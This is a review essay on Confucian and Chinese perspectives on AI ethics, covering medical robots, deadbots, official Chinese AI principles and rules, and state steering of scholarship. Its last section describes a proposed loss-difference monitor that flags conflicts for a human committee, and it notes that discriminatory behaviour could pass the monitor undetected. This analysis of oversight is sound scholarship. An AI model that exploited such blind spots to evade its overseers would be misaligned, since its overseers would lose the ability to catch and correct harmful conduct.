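Mencius called the king's exchange a "humane art" (仁術), a phrase that later became a common description of medicine. 《“仁術”概念與“仁”的價值實現》 (2024) ("The concept of 'humane art' and realising the value of ren") uses the idea to criticise the design of nursing robots. Ren is the source of the art, so it determines the technique's purpose. In practice, ren keeps expanding until it becomes humane government (仁政). The paper concludes that designers should put values first, pay attention to the professional practice of nurses and doctors, and consider public health.

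The point about public health does depend on the idea that ren expands, but that idea also creates a conflict. A ward with one robot could leave it beside a frightened patient all night or send it round thirty beds. Ren towards the patient favours the first and humane government favours the second, and the idea of expansion doesn't settle which should take priority.

Zhang Xinyu, Zhang Yan and Sui Suli (2025), in 《医疗领域人工智能应用的挑战与儒家应对》 ("The challenges of AI in medicine and Confucian responses"), discuss medical AI more generally and identify four problems: patients' trust in doctors, safety, fairness where there are conflicts of interest, and responsibility for harm. As remedies, they propose ren, righteousness (义) and role ethics, which they see as a basis for "value alignment", or getting AI to act on human values. Role ethics is probably the most useful of these. If a diagnostic program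 misses a tumour, the doctor who relied on it still has a duty to the patient, because that duty comes with being the patient's doctor.

It is harder to say why the remedies should be Confucian. Scholars had already argued over this in 2019, when Cheng claimed that AI diagnosis, with its roots in Western medicine and philosophy, stops doctors and patients from finding meaning and developing as persons. Cheng recommended considering AI from the perspective of other traditions, such as Confucianism. A reply, 《儒家如何看待AI診斷技術的發展和應用》 (2019) ("A Confucian perspective on the development of AI diagnostic technology"), objected that Cheng never properly explained why Confucianism in particular would help.

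A Daoist article in the same journal as Zhang, Zhang and Sui's strengthens the objection. In 《AI医疗之“术”与“道”》 ("The 'technique' and 'Way' of AI in healthcare"), Jiang Li (江莉, 2025) advises hospitals to avoid excessive intervention, protect privacy and dignity, care for patients as people and attend to fairness. The warning against interfering with the natural course of life is recognisably Daoist, just as the appeal to roles is recognisably Confucian, but most of the other advice could come from either tradition or from a hospital's ordinary ethics guidelines.

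### Digital likenesses of the dead

Wang Zhenhui (王振辉), a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a much more detailed argument about "deadbots", programs that imitate a dead person using photographs, videos and messages. The paper, 《从尸祭到数字祭》 (2026) ("From personator sacrifice to digital sacrifice"), starts from the *Analects*' requirements of grief in mourning and reverence in sacrifice (19.1).

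According to Wang Zhenhui, Western grief therapy tends to treat grief as a pain that people need help to get through. Confucians see it as another form of love for the dead person. Mourners should express it fully (尽哀) and then moderate it (节哀). A deadbot could help with both. Its likeness makes mourners feel that the person has gone, while conversation offers comfort and perhaps a chance to settle old regrets. Everyday use, however, upsets the balance. It repeatedly reminds people who grieve too much of their loss, and may lead those who grieve too little to feel that nobody has died.

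The other danger is that the machine replaces the person. Cheng Yi, an eleventh-century Confucian, opposed using portraits in sacrifice because, if a single hair was wrong, the family would be sacrificing to somebody else. Wang Zhenhui thinks the real worry is that people will mistake the likeness for the person, however accurate it is. A widow satisfied with the machine would then love anything that could play her husband's part.

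Wang Zhenhui's solution is to confine deadbots to ritual, a proposal Wang justifies with the history of the rites. In early China a living person, the personator (尸), represented the dead and received the offerings. Wooden tablets replaced the personator during the Warring States period, and portraits became popular alongside the tablets from the Tang and Song dynasties onwards. Ming and Qing scholars defended the portraits on the principle that a spirit isn't tied to one kind of object (神无专依). Wang reasons that if a spirit can rest on a tablet or a painting, it can also rest on a robot, which is closer to the personator than either because it moves and answers. After tablets and portraits, "digital sacrifice" could therefore be a third change that revives the oldest form of the rite.

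The robot would stand in an ancestral hall, or appear in an online one, and families would use it at set points in the funeral and on regular sacrifice dates. The *Book of Rites* warns that sacrificing too often leads to irreverence, and too seldom to forgetting. Wang Zhenhui prefers this arrangement to two existing proposals. One would treat deadbots as medical devices for prolonged grief, which would ignore the many other people who want contact with their dead. The other would treat them as temporary aids, but switching them off would be like a second death.

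Wang Zhenhui acknowledges that the argument presupposes a belief in spirits, but thinks that ritual limits would be useful even without one. That may well be true, but the case for putting a machine in the shrine is harder to make without that belief. Wang Zhenhui argues that if the personator is only an actor, the family either mistakes him for the dead or puts on a hollow show. The spirit's presence resolves this dilemma, but only for a family that believes in spirits. Xunzi thought that the noble person regards sacrifice as a human practice, while ordinary people believe they are serving ghosts. This suggests a way out that Wang Zhenhui doesn't consider, since a performance that everyone understands as remembrance needn't be hollow.

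Wang Zhenhui's design also has a practical weakness. It has a core rite and an optional part in which users decide how and how often to talk to the robot. The people most at risk of dependence will presumably choose to talk to it a great deal.

### The mean, unity, harmony and sincerity

Wang Zhenhui's argument about grief has the structure of zhongyong, although Wang doesn't appeal to it. Wang identifies an excess and a deficiency, explains the harm in each, and concludes that there should be a limit on how often people use the machine.

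The programme of the June 2022 forum lists a talk by Wang Daowei (王道維) of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University on AI ethics and the *Zhongyong*'s view of human nature. At the 2024 launch, National Central University reports, Wang proposed training robots in a virtual world, with the *Zhongyong* as the basis for dialogue, until they adjusted their internal parameters and formed an ethics of their own. The *Zhongyong* opens with the statement that heaven confers human nature. Teaching comes afterwards, to cultivate the way that follows from that nature. A robot has no such nature to start with, so its training would have to provide what heaven provides for people, which seems closer to Xunzi than to the *Zhongyong*.

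Wang Hongxia (王紅霞, 2012) argues from the mean (zhongyong) itself in 《以儒家中庸思想探討生命倫理學基本理論和原則》 ("Basic theory and principles of bioethics in the light of the Confucian mean"). Wang reasons that under zhongyong there is an absolute morality, but one also weighs what the moment requires, so the mean can reconcile duties with consequences in medical ethics. No comparable paper seems to derive a conclusion about AI from the mean.

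Ren Ke and Li Min's 《儒家视域下人工智能的伦理困境与规制》 (2024) ("Ethical dilemmas and regulation of AI from a Confucian perspective") uses tianrenheyi, the unity of heaven and humanity, to defend human safety and people's standing as subjects. They match righteousness over profit with workers' rights, respect for ritual and ren with data leaks and the government's credibility, and moral education with ideological security. They attach each concept to a problem that people had already recognised, and some of the pairs could be swapped. Putting righteousness before profit, for instance, is at least as good a reason as respect for ritual not to sell personal data. Tianrenheyi is an especially odd choice for protecting the human subject, since Peng Guoxiang used the related idea of oneness to question human-centred thinking.

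Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026) make more use of their concepts. Their main example is the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, who cuts up oxen with such skill that the work keeps him healthy and happy. They imagine a "smart knife" that does the job better. A "small Way" considers only the worker, the tool and the ox, and by that measure the smart knife is better. A "great Way" also considers society, the environment, ethics and health, so the cost of the knife, its repairs and the transport of cattle to a central plant all count against it. Much of this is ordinary cost accounting, and it would no longer hold if the knife were cheap and portable. The cook would still lose work that is good for him, and that part of the argument does depend on their idea of the Way.

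They also hold that virtue and happiness should go together (德福一致), and derive a practical test from their principles. If a product clearly profits its maker while users gain little and must keep handing over personal information and waiving liability, something is probably wrong. This test is more specific than most appeals to harmony, and a regulator could apply it before any harm occurs.

Speakers discussed both harmony and sincerity at a meeting in Shanghai on 5 November 2025, which Fudan University's *Interdisciplinary Symposium on "AI Governance and Chinese Ethical Wisdom"* (2025) summarises. Fu proposed a relationship of "co-vitality and coexistence" between people and machines, guided by a "rational affection" that combines emotion and reason. Wang Tian'en of Shanghai University based a theory of harmony on the nature of information, arguing that members of a group become more distinct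 when they give a lot to one another (harmony without uniformity) and more alike when they give little (uniformity without harmony). The phrases come from the *Analects*, but the argument rests on the theory of information. The link between reciprocity and individuality needs evidence, since people who constantly exchange messages through the same chatbot might grow more alike.

Zhang Qifeng of Fudan used Wang Yangming's philosophy to ask whether AI could keep an innocent mind and take in human ethical norms, which is the alignment problem in older language. Li Ling, also of Fudan, linked the principle of transparency in AI ethics with sincerity (诚). For Li, transparency includes openness and traceability, while sincerity also involves moral norms and self-cultivation. A company that published accurate documentation but arranged it so that users missed the main risk would be transparent but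 not sincere. Applied this way, the standard of sincerity applies to the people who build and sell the system, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can be sincere.

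## Confucian scholarship and official AI policy

Several official Chinese texts on AI contain words that Confucian scholars also use, such as harmony and self-reflection. Compliance with most of these texts is voluntary. The binding rules that followed rely more on an international vocabulary of fairness, transparency and control.

### Official wording from 2017 to 2022

The 2017 national AI plan dealt with ethics in practical terms. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022) reports that the plan called for research on legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws and an ethical framework. According to Di Toro, it stressed safety, reliability and controlled development. The plan assigned these tasks to officials and researchers rather than to companies.

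The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), released in May of that year, echo traditional thought more clearly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published them with two leading universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). One principle is "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生) between people and AI, which Zhu traces to the traditional philosophy of harmony. The word for symbiosis is a modern term from biology, so the link is a matter of interpretation. The principles are voluntary.

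Their lead drafter was Zeng Yi (曾毅), an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng calls human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted". He says they neglect humanity's relation to nature and would be inappropriate if AI became conscious or a moral agent. Zeng also expects that people, as well as machines, will have to change. Peng Guoxiang made a similar case against anthropocentrism a year later, starting from the oneness of all things.

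In June 2019 a national expert committee, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), issued eight Governance Principles. Under the first, "harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好), AI should conform to human values and promote harmony between people and machines (促进人机和谐). Confucian harmony preserves differences, but under this principle AI has to fit human values. The committee also asked developers and users for self-discipline and called for a system of accountability. However, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, describes all eight principles as "aspirational".

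Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, give the fullest Confucian reading of the Governance Principles. They trace harmony, shared responsibility, tolerance and open collaboration to a tradition in which virtuous leaders guide a community. They also contrast the tone of the European Union's guidelines, under which processes must be transparent, with that of the Chinese principles, under which developers should keep improving transparency. They conclude that the Chinese principles are "not paths to regulation". Their comparison of tone is persuasive, but open collaboration is a common aim in science policy everywhere, and they offer no evidence from the drafting that it came from Confucius.

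The same committee issued its Ethical Norms in September 2021. Article 1 lists harmony (和谐) among their aims, alongside fairness, justice and safety. Di Toro also finds Confucian references in "human–computer harmony and friendliness" and in the call for "self-reflection and self-discipline" (自省自律) at every stage of an AI system's life. The Norms set out eighteen specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that they specify no method of enforcement and no punishment. The committee described the Norms as a way to put its 2019 principles into practice, so the return of "harmony" in 2021 is not independent evidence of Confucian influence.

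The foreign ministry's non-binding position paper of 2022, addressed to other governments, urged each to build an ethical system suited to its national conditions. Di Toro quotes the paper's "people-centered" approach (以人为本) and its principle of "AI for good" (智能向善), and connects 向善 ("turning towards the good") with Mencius. Di Toro stresses that the ministry, unlike the European Commission in its 2019 guidelines, did not claim a special moral status for human beings. Even so, its "people-centered" policy differs from the approach of Zeng, who objects to putting people at the centre.

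### Zeng Yi's proposal at UNESCO

Zeng also served on the expert group that prepared UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Zhu recounts that Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as one of its core values. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体). The negotiators replaced them with "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

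Part of the idea remained in the final text, which includes a demand that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. According to Zhu, experts from various countries saw this as a real case of non-Western values entering a global agreement.

The objections may have had little to do with Confucianism. "A community with a shared future for mankind" is a slogan of Chinese foreign policy, and a delegate could object to endorsing it without knowing anything about the *Analects*. The word "harmony" also had political associations. Zhu doesn't report the delegates' reasons in enough detail to show whether their disagreement was philosophical or diplomatic.

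### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Mainland policy has since moved towards rules with definite duties. In 2026 ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued trial Measures on the ethics review of AI. An appendix to the Fudan report on superintelligence lists the Measures' principles, none of which is a specifically Confucian term: human well-being, respect for the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, openness, privacy, and controllable and trustworthy systems.

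*人工智能时代的科技伦理*, published in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2025), quoted two articles of the Measures before they were issued. Article 9 made universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those with the means were to set up an ethics committee. Under Article 15, reviewers would check fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. For instance, a hospital developing a diagnostic program would have to keep logs that let investigators trace an error to a particular stage and a responsible person. The ethics committees were to include experts in ethics, which could give philosophers, Confucian or not, a formal role in reviewing AI.

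The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules on human-like chatbots, published for comment in December 2025, came closer to the Confucian tradition. They would have required companies to use training data that reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture" as well as socialist core values, though the phrase also covers Daoism and classical poetry. To address users' dependence on chatbots, the draft proposed a practical measure, a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

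Taiwan's legislature passed an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in the same month. Its principles, which include human autonomy, privacy, transparency and accountability, resemble those of international guidelines and contain no Confucian terms. Laws and regulations rarely cite academic articles, so the lack of citations to Confucian scholars is weak evidence that they had no influence in either place.

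Mainland China has yet to draft a general AI law. In 《中国人工智能立法》 ("China's AI legislation"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, proposes that such a law match a system's abilities and level of understanding to the task it performs. Sun mentions the Confucian distinction between knowing and acting as a parallel, alongside one from Aristotle. The legal argument is based on responsibility and proportionality and does not depend on either parallel.

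### What Chinese scholars worried about and cited

Zhu's review is the best record of wider Chinese scholarship on AI ethics in the years when these principles first appeared. On 1 January 2021, Zhu searched CNKI for "AI ethics" in CSSCI journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles. Zhu removed 66 as irrelevant, read the other 262 line by line, and coded the problems, examples, remedies and guidelines in each, along with the authors' gender and affiliation.

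Privacy was the most common concern, appearing in 99 articles, followed by equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88. The last group included the questions that most interested Confucians, such as whether AI could be a moral agent. Of the 166 articles that proposed remedies, 73 recommended structural reforms such as ethics review committees and audits of algorithms, 69 recommended legislation, and 52 recommended ethical principles. Sixty-four proposed defining or redefining the values behind AI, but didn't make clear who should do this or how.

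These authors cited European guidelines more often than Chinese ones. Of the 110 articles that cited any guidelines, more than half cited European documents. The EU's data protection regulation appeared in 43, its guidelines for trustworthy AI in 40, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 37. Only 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government, including 21 that cited the Governance Principles.

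The review cannot show that scholars influenced Chinese policy. Of its 328 search results, 289 came from 2020, too late to have influenced the Beijing and national principles. They may have influenced later laws, since many authors wanted binding rules and the state then passed a personal data law and regulated recommendation algorithms. But Zhu also considers that the government may simply have been tightening its control over technology companies. Testing these explanations would require drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who wrote the rules. The sample also covers AI ethics in general, so even proof that it influenced policy would not show that Confucian ideas did.

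### Why the wording overlaps

Scholars had access to the people drafting policy and often drafted it themselves. China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) describes the national committee as a group of experts in AI and public policy from universities and research institutions. Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, chaired it. Zhu lists Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Li Renhan and Chen Xiaoping as other influential figures, and thinks the guidelines reflect most of these scholars' concerns. None of the five is known as a specialist in Confucian thought. The committee consulted others before it issued the 2021 Norms, so Confucian philosophers may have commented, but there is no evidence that any of them supplied the wording.

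A simpler explanation is that scholars and officials drew on the same political vocabulary. Di Toro notes that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" in 2004, well before the AI documents. The slogan of the Chinese technology company Tencent, "technology for good" (科技向善), uses the same word that Di Toro connects with Mencius. Officials could have found both expressions without reading scholarship on Confucian robots.

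The Communist Party now encourages combining Marxism with China's conditions and with its traditional culture, which it calls the "two integrations" (两个结合). People's Daily (2026) printed a selection of speeches by social scientists, one of which drew on the *Great Learning*'s phrases about investigating things (格物致知) and making one's thoughts sincere (诚意正心) to describe the Party's political virtue. Confucian language in an official text may therefore reflect the Party's current ideology as much as any philosopher's argument.

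The state can also steer scholars. Xi Jinping has said that building a Chinese philosophy and social science comes down to building China's own "knowledge system" (自主的知识体系). The economists Qi Yudong, Zhu Zhenghao and Zhao Zhidong (2025) quote this statement at the start of an article on their own discipline. In May 2026 the Party secretary of Renmin University wrote on the same theme in the newspaper *Study Times*. The article appeared in English as Zhang (2026), *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

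Funding follows this line. For 2026, the Beijing social science fund (北京市社会科学基金, 2026) made the knowledge system its first theme and required applicants under that theme to use the fund's own titles. Under another theme, scholars could choose their own basic questions. In 2024, the National Social Science Fund (国家社会科学基金, 2024) offered major grants on the "two integrations". Its 2025 list (国家社科基金) includes the value alignment of generative AI, the history of Wang Yangming's school, and a "learning of the mind" (心学) for Communists, a phrase that borrows the usual name for Wang's school. These are separate topics, so the list is better evidence that the state supports both AI ethics and Confucian studies than that it ordered scholars to combine them.

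Fu Changzhen's work shows how steering might operate in practice. Fu's 2026 article on seeing and compassion opens with the task of building China's own knowledge system for ethics. In a closing note, Fu acknowledges a major state grant (19ZDA033) for rebuilding that system in contemporary China. The grant may well have encouraged this framing. It is less likely to have created Fu's interest in robots and feeling, since Fu published an article on robot empathy in 2019, the year the grant number indicates. Fu's interpretation of the king, the ox and the sheep also does not depend on the opening sentence.

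The Shanghai symposium of November 2025 also had official sponsors. According to Fudan University, it was part of an activity month of the Shanghai Federation of Social Science Associations. The Shanghai Ethical Society, of which Fu is president, organised it with Fu's university and a Ministry of Education centre for teaching ideological and moral courses. Dong Yahua, of Fudan's School of Marxism, said that teachers of these courses should integrate "mainstream values" into AI principles. But another speaker based a theory of responsibility on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and a third discussed ideas of happiness since the Enlightenment. The sponsors influenced the event and probably the guest list, but did not impose a single philosophy.

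Steering can also affect what scholars leave out. In Zhu's sample, 41 articles used Google as an example of AI's ethical problems and only five used Baidu. The sample contained very little discussion of government systems such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu suggests that authors may have avoided controversy, or that journals may have filtered out criticism, but does not test either idea.

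The evidence suggests that the overlap comes mainly from a common vocabulary and that state funding reinforces it. Influence from scholars is clearest in Zeng's case, because he made a specific proposal and there is a record of what happened to it. But Zeng is a scientist who drew on the idea of harmony, not one of the philosophers who developed the Confucian arguments about robots.

### A contract between people and machines

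The Fudan report of July 2026 is a case of policy affecting scholarship. Its lead author, Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰), and colleagues write that they took their research further because the new ethics review Measures made it urgent to put AI ethics into practice. They also sort ethical issues by whether the issues hinder, fit in with or promote innovation, and name building a strong science and technology nation as the ultimate aim.

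Yang and colleagues think AI ethics is losing its academic character. Principles on their own are weak, so philosophers such as Luciano Floridi try to bring them into law, organisations issue them as rules and engineers turn them into code. Legal scholars, by contrast, are using soft law and declaratory legislation to make the law less rigid and protect innovation. Yang and colleagues consider even laws, rules and code insufficient for superintelligence, and propose an ethical contract between people and machines that both sides can renegotiate.

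In their design, a monitoring program compares the AI model with a reference model as each handles the same conversation. For each small piece of text x, it measures how badly each model predicted what came next, a quantity called the loss (L). It then adds up the differences:

Σ [L_current(x) − L_reference(x)] > τ

If the total passes a threshold, τ, a second program examines the conflict. Suppose a robot has instructions to enter a house to save someone and never to enter a private home. The program labels the contradiction "Both", meaning that an action is both required and forbidden, and the robot suspends its decision. A small language model generates an explanation of the problem for a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. Their ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

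The first step is the weak point, because poor prediction isn't the same as moral difficulty. An unfamiliar dialect could trigger the alarm, while a loan program that discriminated in a familiar way might never trigger it. The committee would also be far too slow in an emergency such as a house fire.

The proposal is also not very Confucian, though Fu and Duan Weiwen are among its expert advisers. Yang and colleagues take the idea of a contract from European philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes. Their main classical Chinese source is a story in the *Han Feizi*, a Legalist text, in which the physician Bian Que warns a ruler as a disease moves from his skin to his marrow. They use it to argue that regulators should act early and match their methods to the stage a risk has reached. Ethical guidance corresponds to the skin and law to the marrow, though in the story the disease cannot be cured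 once it reaches the marrow.

Yang and colleagues would give a superintelligence and an ordinary person equal votes when the contract is revised. This is hard to reconcile with their promise that people keep the final decision. Equal voting also differs from the Confucian view of relationships, in which duties come from people's roles rather than from negotiation between equals.
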